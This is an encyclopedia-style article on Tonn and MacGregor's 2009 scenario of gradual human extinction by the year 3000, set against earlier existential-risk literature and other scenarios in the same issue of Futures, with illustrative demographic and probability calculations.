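# Tonn and MacGregor's "A Singular Chain of Events" (2009): a scenario of human extinction

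## Academic writing on human extinction before 2009

*A singular chain of events*, a nine-page paper by Bruce Tonn and Donald MacGregor, describes one way humans could go extinct, meaning that every living member of *Homo sapiens* dies. In its scenario, a rapid loss of population leads to a long decline of civilization and technology. A change in the global environment then catches the survivors unprepared, and the last person suffocates by the year 3000. The journal *Futures* published the paper in December 2009, in an issue on human extinction.

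### What a scenario is

Tonn and MacGregor call their story a scenario. In futures studies, the academic study of possible futures, a scenario is a written narrative of a sequence of events that could happen, not necessarily a prediction. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, traces this use of the word to Herman Kahn, who worked at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Kahn described different sequences of events that could lead to nuclear war with the Soviet Union, each rather like a film synopsis, to persuade the US Air Force that the same starting point could have many outcomes.

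Two corporate planners who consulted Kahn in the 1960s, Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of Royal Dutch Shell, kept the word "scenario" but used it to mean alternative end states. Wilson's team described four versions of the American consumer market in 1980, and Wack's team described two versions of the international oil business up to 2000. Neither team paid much attention to how the world would get there. Tonn and MacGregor returned to Kahn's kind of scenario, which follows a sequence of events. An extinction scenario needs this approach because its end state is always a planet without people, and the interest lies in the steps that lead there.

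Kahn and Wack both refused to assign probabilities to their scenarios, Wack because numbers made a scenario look like a forecast. Millett, after more than 100 scenario projects, favored probabilities because people who have to put a number on a judgment must also explain it, and colleagues can then criticize the explanation. Analysts at the Battelle Memorial Institute, where Millett had worked, listed up to 24 factors for a scenario, gave each factor two to four possible outcomes with starting probabilities, and asked experts how much each outcome would raise or lower the chances of the others. Without such a method, a reader can find every step of a thousand-year scenario believable and still not know how likely the whole scenario is.

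### Hazards one at a time

Novelists took up extinction long before academics did. Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826) follows the sole survivor of a series of disasters, the worst of them a plague. In *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, Beard and Bronson (2023) credit Isaac Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* as the first non-fiction book to classify the whole range of possible catastrophes. Scientists working on nuclear winter in the early 1980s traced cause and effect in more detail. They described how burning cities would put soot into the stratosphere, which would block sunlight and make crops fail. The astronomer Carl Sagan warned in a magazine article that nuclear war could cut humanity to prehistoric numbers or fewer, and that extinction was a real possibility.

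The philosopher John Leslie published *The End of the World* in 1996. *Bibliography* (Baum, 2011), a list of 115 works on global catastrophe, includes eight by Leslie from 1989 to 1997, several of them on the doomsday argument. Its defenders treat themselves as random samples from all the people who will ever live. Suppose that total is either 100 billion or 100 trillion, with both equally likely beforehand. A random person is certain to be among the first 100 billion if the total is the smaller one, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance if it is the larger. Anyone that early therefore has strong evidence for the smaller total, and so for an early end. Unlike a scenario, the argument yields a probability of extinction without naming anything that might cause it.

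Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, thought that the argument's conditions do not hold in our actual case. His own approach was to list the causes. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave the field its central term. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. (Bostrom's own wording concerns "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would cover successors to our species.) He sorted such risks into four classes:

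- Bangs: intelligent life dies out in a relatively sudden disaster, by accident or by design.
- Crunches: human life goes on, but humanity permanently loses the chance to develop into something more advanced, which Bostrom calls posthumanity.
- Shrieks: posthumanity arrives in a form that realizes only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
- Whimpers: a posthuman civilization arises and then gradually loses nearly everything of value.

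Bostrom discussed the hazards in each class separately. He ranked the bangs roughly by probability, with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology at the top, nuclear war next, and asteroids and runaway global warming at the bottom. He left out supervolcanoes, loss of biodiversity and a gradual loss of fertility because he thought they were too unlikely to cause human extinction.

A slow extinction in stages has no obvious place in this scheme. It is too gradual to be a bang, and it can't be a crunch because nobody survives, or a whimper because humanity never reaches the posthuman stage. Bostrom recognized the gap, noting that some people might live through a nuclear war and still suffer civilizational collapse, the loss of large-scale institutions, industry and technical knowledge. Their descendants might not be able to rebuild, because the easily extracted coal, oil and ores would be gone.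 He left open whether a primitive human society would be any harder to wipe out than another animal species, adding, "But let's not try that experiment." He judged crunches much less probable than bangs and advised readers not to let crunches dominate their thinking.

Bostrom subjectively estimated the overall chance of an existential disaster at no less than 25%. He wrote that one way to reach such a figure is to give each failure mode a probability and add them up. This works for separate disasters, but a disaster that kills only because an earlier one has weakened its victims needs its own entry. Bostrom also warned of "good-story bias". People learn about the future largely from fiction, so they may overestimate the likelihood of futures that make good plots. Extinction scenarios written as narratives are open to this criticism.

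Books and articles over the next few years mostly discussed how large the danger was and how much to spend on reducing it. In a passage of *Our Final Century* (2003) quoted by Beard and Bronson, the astronomer Martin Rees gave our present civilization no better than even odds of surviving the century, though people could outlive its collapse. Richard Posner, a US appeals court judge, reviewed several catastrophic risks in *Catastrophe* (2004), along with the failure of policy and conventional risk assessment to deal with them. The health economist Jason Matheny examined the cost of prevention in "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction" (2007), whose opening paragraphs appear in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Jason G. Matheny, MBA, MPH*. He searched two databases of economics and social science and found virtually nothing on the cost-effectiveness of reducing extinction risk. His own worked example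 dealt with preventing a single hazard, asteroid impacts.

In 2008 Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* brought together 25 authors to write about risks of serious harm to humanity worldwide, whether or not they end in extinction. The editors set the threshold for a global catastrophe at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, though ÓhÉigeartaigh notes in *Extinction of the human species* (2025) that researchers still have no single precise definition of global catastrophic risk. Ten million deaths would have been about 0.15% of the world's population in 2008, so most events above that threshold come nowhere near extinction. To cause extinction, ÓhÉigeartaigh writes, a catastrophe would have to remove virtually everyone across all the environments people inhabit and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce.

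Baum (2009), reviewing the book, observed that separate research communities had traditionally studied these risks one by one, and praised the editors for trying to change that. Putting the risks in one volume let readers compare them and spot common problems, such as how to regulate technologies that also do a lot of good, but the book still gave each of its thirteen risks a separate chapter. The chapter on social collapse comes closest to describing a chain of events, because it is about how a breakdown of society could turn a small catastrophe into a large one.

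The Oxford conference of July 2008 produced numbers in the same format. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. These were the medians:

| Hazard | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 30% | 4% |
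| Biggest engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotech accident | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 1% | 0.03% |
| Overall | not asked | 19% |

Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a grain of salt". The survey was informal, they left out non-responses, some of which may have meant a probability of zero, and they expected several cognitive biases to affect the answers. The median estimate for a billion deaths was 100 times the median for extinction in the case of a natural pandemic, and ten times in the case of nuclear war. The experts thought a billion deaths quite possible but extinction much less likely. Tonn and MacGregor's scenario covers the stage between these two outcomes, when most people have died and the fate of the rest is undecided.

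The survey had no row for a combination of causes, such as a pandemic that destroys civilization followed by a change in climate that kills the survivors. A participant who expected this could include it only in the overall figure or the space for other suggestions. The eight extinction medians add up to about 17.6%, close to the overall 19%. This comparison is weak evidence, because medians need not add up to the overall figure and the rows for war overlap, but it doesn't suggest that participants gave combinations much weight.

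In October 2008, the Institute for the Future (IFTF), a forecasting organization, opened *SUPERSTRUCT* (2008), a game about threats that combine to cause human extinction. Players received a report, dated 2019, from an invented body called the Global Extinction Awareness System. The report predicts human extinction by 2042 from five "superthreats": pandemic disease, failure of the food system, struggles over energy, conflict over surveillance and security, and mass migration. None of the five could cause extinction alone, but each makes the others worse, until civilization is so weak that a run of superstorms, a regional war or a new disease is enough to bring it down. The forecast has no value as evidence, since the simulation behind it is as fictional as the organization. The report also treats the collapse of the population and the extinction of the species as almost interchangeable. But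 its logic is the same as the one Tonn set out in *Futures* in 2007.

### Tonn's papers in *Futures*

Bruce Tonn worked in the political science department of the University of Tennessee in Knoxville. The US Department of Energy's record of *A Singular Chain of Events* also links the 2009 paper to Oak Ridge National Laboratory and lists the department's office for energy efficiency and renewable energy as its sponsor. Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*, compared ways of estimating the probability of extinction and recommended combining them. Tonn and Stiefel (2014), in *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*, considered what society should do when an estimate exceeds the acceptable level. Donald MacGregor appears in Baum's bibliography only as Tonn's co-author, on the scenario and on *Are we doomed?* (2009), their introduction to the December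 issue.

The same bibliography lists six papers that Tonn wrote alone for *Futures* before that issue, starting with "Transcending oblivion" in 1999. The title refers to surviving the death of the Sun by settling life from Earth outside the solar system in time. This gave Tonn an unusual reason for worrying about human extinction. "Distant futures and the environment" (Tonn, 2002) argues that humans have a duty to keep Earth-life going even after the Earth becomes uninhabitable, and that they matter because they may be the only species intelligent enough to do it. Tonn also assumed there that a catastrophic die-off of other species would kill off humans too, whereas Bostrom, in the same year, left loss of biodiversity off his list of bangs. The disagreement is important because Tonn's conclusion that such a die-off must be prevented depends on that assumption.

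Tonn (2007), in *Futures sustainability*, turned this into three principles: ensure that Earth-life survives into the distant future, ensure that *Homo sapiens* does, and protect the potential to transcend oblivion. He took seriously the view that the planet might be better off without us, and answered it with a small calculation. Let *p*₁ be the probability that humans avoid extinction and get life off the planet, *p*₂ the probability that new intelligent life would evolve if they died out, and *p*₃ the probability that the newcomers would then succeed. Human extinction is the better bet for Earth-life only if

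*p*₂ × *p*₃ > *p*₁.

If a second intelligent species would be no better at it than we are, *p*₃ equals *p*₁, and the inequality fails because *p*₂ is less than one. The argument therefore depends on the second species doing much better than us. Tonn thought that very hard to justify, because the second species could just as easily do worse.

Much of the 2009 scenario already appears, in separate pieces, in the paper's discussion of threats. Tonn argued that nuclear war would probably not kill everyone and that healthy people could be quarantined from a deadly germ. He thought few if any of the threats he listed could end the species by themselves, but "an unlikely sequence of events certainly has the potential to do so", and he said researchers needed to assess such sequences. He included rapid global cooling among the threats to all oxygen-breathing life because it could "lower sea floors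 enough to foster massive oxidation", reducing the oxygen in the air until animals suffocated. He also worried that a series of catastrophes could wipe out scientific and technical knowledge while leaving people alive.

Tonn's earlier work also contains the timescale used in "A Singular Chain of Events". He expected concentrated energy sources to run out and thought it arguable that humanity had about 1,000 years to build societies that could do without them. After that, technological civilization would probably collapse and population would fall steeply. He gave no calculation for the 1,000 years, but he did calculate that finding a suitable political system by experiment would take 15,000 years, assuming 100 candidate systems, 100 trials of each, 300 years per trial and 200 countries to run them in.

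Tonn illustrated how a government might plan over such periods by imagining a rule that the risk of human extinction must never exceed one in 10 billion. Two years later, in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction* (2009), he argued for a far stricter limit. He derived an acceptable risk from each of three obligations to people not yet born, which he called the Fairness Criterion, the Unfinished Business Criterion and the Maintaining Options Criterion. All three figures were at or below 10⁻²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion.

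It is hard to see how anyone could show that humanity meets such a standard, even for asteroids alone over a single century. ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the chance of an impact by a body more than a kilometre across in the coming century at one in 120,000. To stay within 10⁻²⁰, the chance that such an impact would kill everyone would have to be below about one in 800 trillion, and nobody can estimate such a chance that precisely. The standard does explain why Tonn would spend nine journal pages on a sequence of events that he considered unlikely, since even a chain of disasters with a one-in-a-billion chance of running to its end would be 100 billion times too probable.

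## The scenario, from population collapse to the last death

Tonn and MacGregor divide their scenario into three stages, which they call blocks. The first takes only a few years, the second brings further deaths as civilization and its technology regress, and the third consists of global environmental events. This outline is based on the abstract of *A Singular Chain of Events*, which gives no triggers, population figures, dates for the blocks or cause for the asphyxiation.

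### The three blocks

The opening events leave survivors, perhaps many. In their introduction to the journal issue, Tonn and MacGregor accept that the last humans would be hard to kill, though an unlikely combination of risks might do it. Goux-Baudiment (2009), in *Tomorrow will die*, thought that almost no single event short of the planet bursting could end the species, but that a chain of events might. Anyone who agrees has to explain what happens to the people who survive the first disaster, and most of the scenario is about them.

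The speed of the first losses probably matters as much as their size. If the population fell just as far over two centuries, people could close factories in an orderly way, move closer together and train successors. A collapse within a few years would allow none of that. If it killed 99% of people at random, a skill shared by 1,000 people would have about ten practitioners left, scattered around a world without reliable transport. A skill known to only 50 people would have a 60% chance of disappearing (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.6).

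That would lead naturally into the second block, in which the technological base and the population shrink together. Each decline probably worsens the other. Modern farming depends on fertilizer, fuel, pumps and spare parts, so when factories stop, harvests fall and people die, which leaves fewer people to run whatever still works. This cycle slows once the population is small enough to live by simple farming. People farmed for thousands of years without engines, so the regression could stop well short of extinction.

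In this reading, the earlier disasters contribute to extinction by leaving people unable to deal with the environmental events that follow, so a change that an industrial society would have survived becomes deadly. The earlier disasters might also help cause the environmental events, but the outline doesn't require this.

Asphyxiation is an unusual but effective way to end such a story. Famine, cold and disease tend to leave survivors, such as people on an island the disease never reaches or in a valley with a good harvest. If the air becomes unbreathable everywhere, these people die too, because nobody can go without oxygen for more than a few minutes or easily store a supply. The word "global" and the way the last person dies suggest that this happens worldwide. Tonn's 2007 paper described one way for the atmosphere to lose oxygen, but the 2009 scenario may not use it.

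The year 3000 was 991 years away when the paper came out. *Beliefs about human extinction* (Tonn, 2009), published in the same issue, reported a web survey of almost 600 people, 45% of whom believed that humans will become extinct. Many of that 45% thought it could happen within 500 to 1,000 years, while others put it 5,000 or more years away. The scenario's date is near the far end of the 500-to-1,000-year range, although the survey answers are not evidence of when extinction will happen. According to its publisher's description, Tonn's later *Anticipation, Sustainability, Futures and Human Extinction* (2021) also calls for anticipating threats over millennia as well as decades.

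### Why the scenario needs a third block

A calculation shows how much it would take for the survivors to dwindle away during the regression without a final disaster. The figures are this reference's own illustration, not Tonn and MacGregor's.

The world had about 6.8 billion people in 2009. Suppose that the first block kills 99% of them and is over by 2050. That leaves 68 million people and 950 years. If the population falls by a constant fraction *r* each year, it reaches a single person in the year 3000 when

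68,000,000 × (1 − *r*)⁹⁵⁰ = 1,

which gives an *r* of about 1.9%. The population has to halve 26 times, once every 36 and a half years. A deadlier first block helps less than one might expect:

| Killed in the first block | Survivors | Yearly decline needed | Years per halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 680 million | 2.1% | 32 |
| 99% | 68 million | 1.9% | 37 |
| 99.9% | 6.8 million | 1.6% | 42 |
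| 99.99% | 680,000 | 1.4% | 49 |
| 99.9999% | 6,800 | 0.9% | 75 |

Going from 68 million survivors to 680,000 is a 99% drop, but it accounts for only about seven of the 26 halvings needed to reach one person.

If the population declines by 1.9% a year, each 25-year generation is about 62% as large as the one before, and the average woman has about 1.25 children who live to have children of their own. If half of all children died young, as they might without modern medicine, women would average about 2.5 births, compared with the four needed to keep the population level. This would have to continue for 38 generations. A few centuries of growth would undo much of the decline, and the population would then have to fall faster in the other centuries to make up for it.

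If the survivors' population instead grew by 0.1% a year, 68 million people would become about 167 million after 900 years. That growth rate is only two percentage points higher than the one that leads to extinction.

Survivors would also live in many separate groups, which an average doesn't show. For example, 99% of the 68 million might belong to groups that shrink by 1.9% a year, and the other 1%, or 680,000 people, to groups that grow by 0.1%. After 900 years, the shrinking groups would have two or three people left in total, while the growing groups would have almost 1.7 million. A slow decline therefore leads to extinction only if every group dies out, including the best placed.

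The calculation is too strict in one respect, because a very small population can die out through bad luck or inbreeding before a steady decline would bring it to zero. If extinction became inevitable once only 1,000 people remained, a decline of about 1.2% a year would be enough. Even then, the population would have to halve every 59 years for 950 years.

Some demographers do foresee extinction through gradual decline, and on a shorter timescale. *Human Extinction* (2025) uses the child-adult ratio, the number of children aged 0 to 4 divided by the number of people aged 15 to 44. It extrapolates the drop in this ratio between 2020 and 2025 and projects extinction by 2394. Starting from about 8 billion people, the population would shrink by an average of roughly 6% a year, three times the rate in the example above. The decline can be this fast because the ratio keeps falling until there are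 hardly any children to replace the adults.

The projection is a poor guide to what Tonn and MacGregor's survivors would do. It extends five years of data over more than three and a half centuries, so it shows what would follow if the trend never changed, but gives little reason to expect that. The low birth rates behind it also come largely from societies with reliable contraception and long schooling, which people living through a technological regression would probably lose. *Human Extinction* includes an even more extreme case, "unrealistic but possible", in which fertility went to zero in 2024. With no births, the species would be gone within one long human lifetime.

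If a late event kills everyone, the scenario needs none of these assumptions. Whether the surviving population is shrinking, stable or growing slowly doesn't matter if the air becomes unbreathable for everyone. But the scenario then depends on a coincidence, because the event has to happen while people still can't cope with it.

The size of the coincidence depends on how often such events occur. If they come at random and nothing people do affects them, an event that happens on average once in 10,000 years has a 9% chance of occurring within 900 years. The chance is 0.9% for an event that happens once in 100,000 years and 0.09% for one that happens once in a million.

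The higher rates are hard to believe for natural events. *Homo sapiens* survived without industry for at least 200,000 years, through ice ages and large eruptions. This record is weaker evidence than it looks, since only a species that survived can look back on one. But it suggests that losing industry is not enough to make ordinary environmental change fatal to the species. ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that human extinction would require events that either have been very unlikely historically or have no precedent. Environmental change caused by humans could be unprecedented, in which case the long natural record would be little help in estimating its probability.

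### What technology does in the scenario

In the outline, technology need not cause the first deaths. ÓhÉigeartaigh divides possible causes of extinction into external threats, such as an asteroid impact, and threats that people create, such as war or a catastrophic physics accident. Either kind could start the scenario if it killed quickly and left survivors, and the later blocks work the same way in both cases.

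The loss of technology has a much clearer role. Tonn and MacGregor put the regression of the "technological base" between the first deaths and the final environmental events, and describe the people who face those events as unprepared, presumably because of the regression. They may have no instruments to detect a slow change in the atmosphere and no science to explain it. Without long-distance communication, a group that finds a remedy can't tell the others.

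Worse, losing technology can set off the second disaster. Scientific American's *When Global Catastrophes Collide* describes a society that uses climate engineering to hold temperatures down while greenhouse gases stay in the air. Another catastrophe then stops the climate engineering, and temperatures rise quickly just as people are struggling to recover. Whether climate engineering is a good idea therefore depends partly on how likely other catastrophes are and how much they would weaken people's ability to keep it going or endure the warming.

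In this double catastrophe, the first disaster brings on the second. If Tonn and MacGregor's environmental events arose in a similar way, the coincidence in their chain would mostly disappear. But warming after an interruption would arrive within years or decades, when some survivors might still remember how industrial society worked, whereas the 2009 scenario allows centuries of regression. Fast warming would also kill mainly through heat and failed harvests, which, unlike suffocation, would leave some people alive.

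Calling the survivors unprepared suggests that preparation would have helped, but this too is an inference. Whether a society with its technology intact could have lived through the ending depends on what goes wrong with the air. If the only problem is too little oxygen to breathe, people could make more by passing an electric current through water. A person uses a little under a kilogram of oxygen a day, which takes roughly 5 kilowatt-hours to make this way. A million people would therefore need a steady supply of about 220 megawatts, less than a quarter of what one large power station produces.

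People in sealed shelters would need oxygen, but it would be harder for them to grow food, remove carbon dioxide and replace worn-out machines, and no one has kept a closed settlement going for generations. But a society that still had its industry would not have to save everyone to avoid extinction. If 6.8 billion people faced the disaster and one in 10,000 reached a working shelter, 680,000 would still be alive. Most people would die with or without industry, but people who had lost it would have no shelters, while a society that kept it would go extinct only if every shelter failed.

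Advanced technology could be the best defense against the last disaster, but it would protect people only if somebody noticed the danger and built the shelters in time. Technology might also have caused the first disaster, so the scenario doesn't clearly show whether more technology makes extinction more or less likely.

### Putting a probability on the chain

A chain of this sort has a simple formula. Write *A* for the rapid loss of population, *B* for the regression and *C* for an environmental event that kills the survivors. The probability that all three happen is

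P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) × P(*C* given *A* and *B*).

The probability of each link in the causal chain depends on the links before it. For *C*, it is the chance that an environmental event kills the remaining people after humanity has already lost most of its population and its technology. The chance that the same event would kill everyone alive today could be far smaller.

In an invented example, if *A* has a 10% chance, *B* has a 20% chance once *A* has happened, and *C* has a 1% chance once both have happened, the whole chain has a probability of 0.02%, or one in 5,000. Adding detail can make the story easier to picture, but it can only lower the probability, because each further condition also has to be met. The 0.02% covers only this route, and there may be many other routes to extinction.

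In 2013, Tonn and Stiefel found that no existing estimate of extinction risk rested on a rigorous, suitable method, and they assessed seven candidate methods. One of the two that apply directly to a scenario like this is the Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which each event has a set of probabilities, one for every combination of the events that feed into it. The three blocks would fit easily into such a diagram, and scientists could supply estimates for individual links.

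Their other relevant method gives experts extinction scenarios as anchors, or reference points, before asking for a probability. This is much less work, and it makes experts consider a particular way the species could end. But a vivid story can push their estimates up, which is the good-story bias Bostrom warned about in 2002. Estimating the links separately would reduce this bias to some extent, since an expert on atmospheric oxygen would not need to find the whole story convincing.

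The risk can also change over time. In their 2014 paper, Tonn and Stiefel set out patterns of lower and upper probabilities of human extinction over 1,000 years, about the length of the 2009 scenario. Using two figures shows how much is unknown, and following them over time shows when the danger grows. With the invented numbers above, the chance that this chain runs to its end rises from 0.02% at the start to 0.2% once most people have died and 1% once civilization has regressed, when people are least able to reduce the risk.

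## The other extinction scenarios in the 2009 issue of Futures

Tonn and MacGregor edited the December 2009 issue and wrote its thousand-year scenario. Their editorial, *Are we doomed?*, covers nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroid collisions. In their view, killing the last humans would be hard, but such risks might combine to do it.

Several contributors wrote extinction scenarios covering very different lengths of time. *The seventh mass extinction* (Carpenter and Bishop, 2009) spans only about 70 years, Goux-Baudiment's scenario 150 years, and *Gaia bites back* (Jones, 2009) about 500. *World on fire* (Morgan, 2009) describes two ways civilization could destroy itself, either of which might also end the species. Pérez (2021) details Morgan's argument in a long Spanish summary with the same title.

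| Scenario | Time span | First cause | Number of causes | Final cause of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and Bishop | 2010 to about 2080 | Global warming | Three | Impact, then famine, floods and glaciation |
| Morgan, nuclear | About a century | Nuclear war, most likely by accident | One | Radiation and nuclear winter, possibly with survivors |
| Morgan, climate | About a century | Burning of fossil fuels | One | Heat, possibly with survivors |
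| Goux-Baudiment | 150 years | Climate change or other present trends | Many | – |
| Jones | About 500 years | Human and planetary feedbacks | One linked process | Heat beyond human tolerance |
| *A Singular Chain of Events* | Until the year 3000 | Events that kill many people in a few years | Three groups of events | Asphyxiation |

The table follows the papers' abstracts and, for Morgan, Pérez's summary. The dash means that the abstract doesn't specify a final cause.

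### How the scenarios reach extinction

Carpenter and Bishop's scenario is the closest in structure to Tonn and MacGregor's, with three disasters in a row. First, warming brings famine, flooding and wars over resources. A new world order and more terrorism then lead to the release of a series of deadly engineered organisms. Finally, an impact causes earthquakes, tsunamis, glaciation, and more famine and flooding. Many other species die out too. Carpenter and Bishop also wrote the issue's review of earlier mass extinctions, and their scenario draws on evidence and speculation about what caused those extinctions.

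Hunger and war could encourage terrorism, but they don't make an asteroid or comet impact more likely. ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the chance of a natural impact by a body more than a kilometre across at one in 120,000 per century, or about one in 170,000 over 70 years. If the chain depends on such an impact, it can't be more probable than that, even if the first two disasters are certain. A smaller, more common impact might cause extinction if people were already weak enough, but its effects would still have to reach survivors everywhere.

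Goux-Baudiment avoids this sort of coincidence by using only trends and knowledge that already existed, at least in theory, with no radical break. In the scenario, people make matters worse through apathy, inefficiency, political calculation and a habit of underestimating the danger. Goux-Baudiment concedes that 150 years may look unrealistically short for an extinction, but says that 50 years more or less would not affect the story's coherence. Goux-Baudiment calls the result "a very possible" future.

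The scenario uses only familiar trends, which makes each step easier to believe, but ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks extinction would require something historically very improbable or unprecedented. The scenario could fit this view if familiar trends reached unfamiliar levels. It would then depend on how far the trends go, and their existence today would only weakly support it.

Jones and Morgan both rely on positive feedback, in which a change causes more of the same change. Morgan's example is permafrost, the frozen ground of the far north. Warming thaws it, the thawed ground releases methane and carbon dioxide, and these gases trap more heat, which thaws more ground. In Jones's scenario, human and planetary feedbacks push the whole system of life on Earth, or Gaia, into a new steady state, with a temperature below the boiling point of water but above what people can tolerate.

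Jones also suggests that human development and progress could flourish up to the "bitter end". Jones's people could therefore still have science and industry when the heat kills them, unlike Tonn and MacGregor's survivors, who are unprepared after a long regression. This makes the deaths in Jones's scenario harder to explain, since a flourishing society could presumably keep some sealed buildings cool. However, the feedbacks in that scenario end in "terminal system failures", which might cut off power and food before anyone could adapt.

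Morgan starts from a question the physicist Stephen Hawking asked online in 2006: how can the human race last another 100 years? The nuclear scenario relies heavily on a website by Carol Moore, who sorts the ways a nuclear war could begin into accident, aggression, pre-emption and retaliation. Moore assumes any exchange will escalate until the combatants have fired most of the world's 20,000 nuclear weapons, because each side fears losing the weapons it doesn't use. An accident seems the most likely way for a war to begin. The United States and Russia can launch on warning, before confirming an attack, so a false alarm could lead to full-scale war within half an hour.

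To show how small risks add up, Morgan cites Alan Phillips's list of 20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war. If each had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of avoiding war through all 20 was 82% (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82), about the same as the chance of surviving one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette. If each had a 10% chance, the chance of avoiding war through just seven was less than half (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). The 1% and 10% figures are hypothetical, and the calculation covers only the chance that a nuclear war starts, which is very different from the chance that it kills everyone.

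Morgan leaves room for survivors in both scenarios. After a nuclear war, a remnant of mutated, "subhuman" creatures might live on, but Morgan considers the question of extinction moot by then because civilization has gone. For the climate scenario, Morgan quotes James Lovelock, the scientist behind the Gaia theory, who predicted that billions would die and a few breeding pairs would survive in the Arctic. Morgan mourns the loss of human culture and of all the generations who would have followed, a "second death" on top of the deaths of the living. But a few breeding pairs can have descendants, and Tonn and MacGregor's later blocks cover whether those descendants recover or die out.

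### A framework, a scale and a novel

*Human extinction scenario frameworks* (Lopes et al., 2009) covers how people should write such scenarios. A catalogue summary of the editorial calls the issue's framework for this the first ever. Lopes et al. argue that thinking about what could make the planet unable to support life helps people prepare, and perhaps change course before a catastrophe. Even an improbable scenario can do that if it shows people where they could intervene. In Tonn and MacGregor's scenario, people might intervene before the first losses or during the regression, while there is still technical knowledge to save.

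In *Introduction*, the editorial of a later *Futures* issue on catastrophic threats, Baum and Tonn (2015) observed that most work in the field was still about the ethics, probability, nature and size of the threats rather than practical responses. There was plenty of research on confronting particular dangers such as nuclear war, but much less on confronting them together.

Coates's *Risks and threats to civilization, humankind, and the earth* (2009) offered policymakers a scale of devastation based on deaths, a timeframe running from the present to the end of the Earth, and a set of questions to guide decisions. Coates wanted to get beyond the hype around events such as the 9/11 attacks, and complained that people paid too little attention to the timing of astrophysical catastrophes and to preparing for them. Coates had already co-written a report on the subject, *Risks to Humankind*, for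 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment in 1979.

Counting deaths works well for comparing disasters that most people survive, but less well near extinction. A disaster that killed 99% of people would come within 1% of the highest possible toll, yet leave 68 million survivors, roughly the population of a large European country. Most of the thousand years in Tonn and MacGregor's scenario pass after the initial collapse, when further deaths would add little to the toll.

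*A literary human extinction scenario* (Tonn and Tonn, 2009), also in the issue, summarizes Mary Shelley's *The Last Man*, relates it to modern futures studies, and uses it to introduce the history of apocalyptic writing. According to *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), Shelley set the novel's deaths in the last decades of the 21st century and was probably influenced by the loss of her husband and many of her friends. In an earlier French novel with the same title, by Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville (1805), humanity dwindles through infertility. Novelists had therefore described both a series of disasters and a gradual decline about two centuries before the *Futures* papers.

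Baum's bibliography lists one more essay from the issue, by Peter Seidel, with the title "Is it inevitable that evolution self-destruct?"

### A survey of beliefs about extinction

The last paper in the issue, Tonn's *Beliefs about human extinction*, reports a web survey in which 45% of respondents expected humans to become extinct. It appears to be the survey that Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad first reported in *Cognitive representations of the future* (2006), with 572 respondents from 24 countries and the same 45%.

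To find the 572 respondents, Tonn and Conrad (*Thinking About the Future*, 2007) emailed the survey's address to their own contacts and to mailing lists between January and April 2004, and asked people to pass it on. Anyone could answer. Three-quarters of the respondents lived in the United States and 44.5% had a postgraduate degree. Tonn and Conrad say that such a sample can't show what share of any country's population holds a belief. They were more interested in how the answers related to one another, though they were surprised that the 45% was so high.

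The wording of the question may explain some of it. Respondents could only answer yes or no to "Do you believe that humankind will become extinct?" Because the question gave no date, someone who expects humans to last until the Sun dies would answer yes, as would someone who expects a nuclear war next year.

Tonn used logistic regression to look for characteristics that predicted a yes. This method estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of an answer when the others stay the same. Secular people were more likely than Protestants to expect extinction, and older people were more likely than younger ones. People who thought humans have little control over their future were also more likely to expect it, as were people who thought about the future more and could imagine possible futures better. These correlations come from an unrepresentative sample, and they don't show, for example,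 that practice at imagining the future makes people expect extinction. The earlier report by Tonn and colleagues also found that people who imagined the future clearly tended to be optimistic about it. The two results are compatible if many of these people thought extinction was a long way off.

Baum and Tonn describe a later survey that did include a time frame. Randle and Eckersley surveyed people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, and 39% put the probability that humans would be "wiped out in the next 100 years" at 30% or more. The two surveys' questions and samples differ too much to show whether people became more worried.

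The 2004 respondents also had trouble picturing anything far ahead. To the median respondent, "future" meant ten years from now, and their imagination went "dark" at around 15 to 20 years. Most readers of a story set over a thousand years can't picture a period that long.

### The long regression, and stories compared with lists

Tonn and MacGregor's scenario lasts a thousand years, about twice as long as Jones's and 14 times as long as Carpenter and Bishop's. A child born at the start of Carpenter and Bishop's scenario could live to see its end. Tonn and MacGregor's is the only one of these scenarios with a long regression between the first disaster and the last. Some 40 generations separate the first deaths from the last, enough time for people to forget what their ancestors knew, including industrial society itself.

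A rare event is also more likely in a longer scenario. Over a thousand years, the chance of a large impact rises to about one in 12,000. But survivors have more time to recover too. Less than nine centuries separate the First Crusade from the first Moon landing, so the scenario needs a reason why the survivors' descendants don't rebuild.

A writer can avoid this kind of question in a list of hazards, but not in a narrative. A list can include "nuclear war" without details of who survives or what they eat, but a writer who has to get from one disaster to the next must say something about both. The order of events also matters in a story, though not in a list. Tonn and MacGregor's environmental events are presumably deadlier because they come last. The Stanford Existential Risk Initiative's *Extinction Scenarios for 2075* makes a similar case for scenarios, arguing that people who study risks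 separately miss how one disaster can set off others.

Lists are better than narratives for measuring and comparing hazards. Tonn and Stiefel's criteria for judging methods of estimating extinction risk include how well a method models the extinction itself, whether it can use scientific estimates of the contributing events, and how easily non-experts can follow it. A narrative does better on the first criterion and probably the third, but a list makes it easier to attach a scientific estimate to each hazard and to see which hazards nobody has studied.

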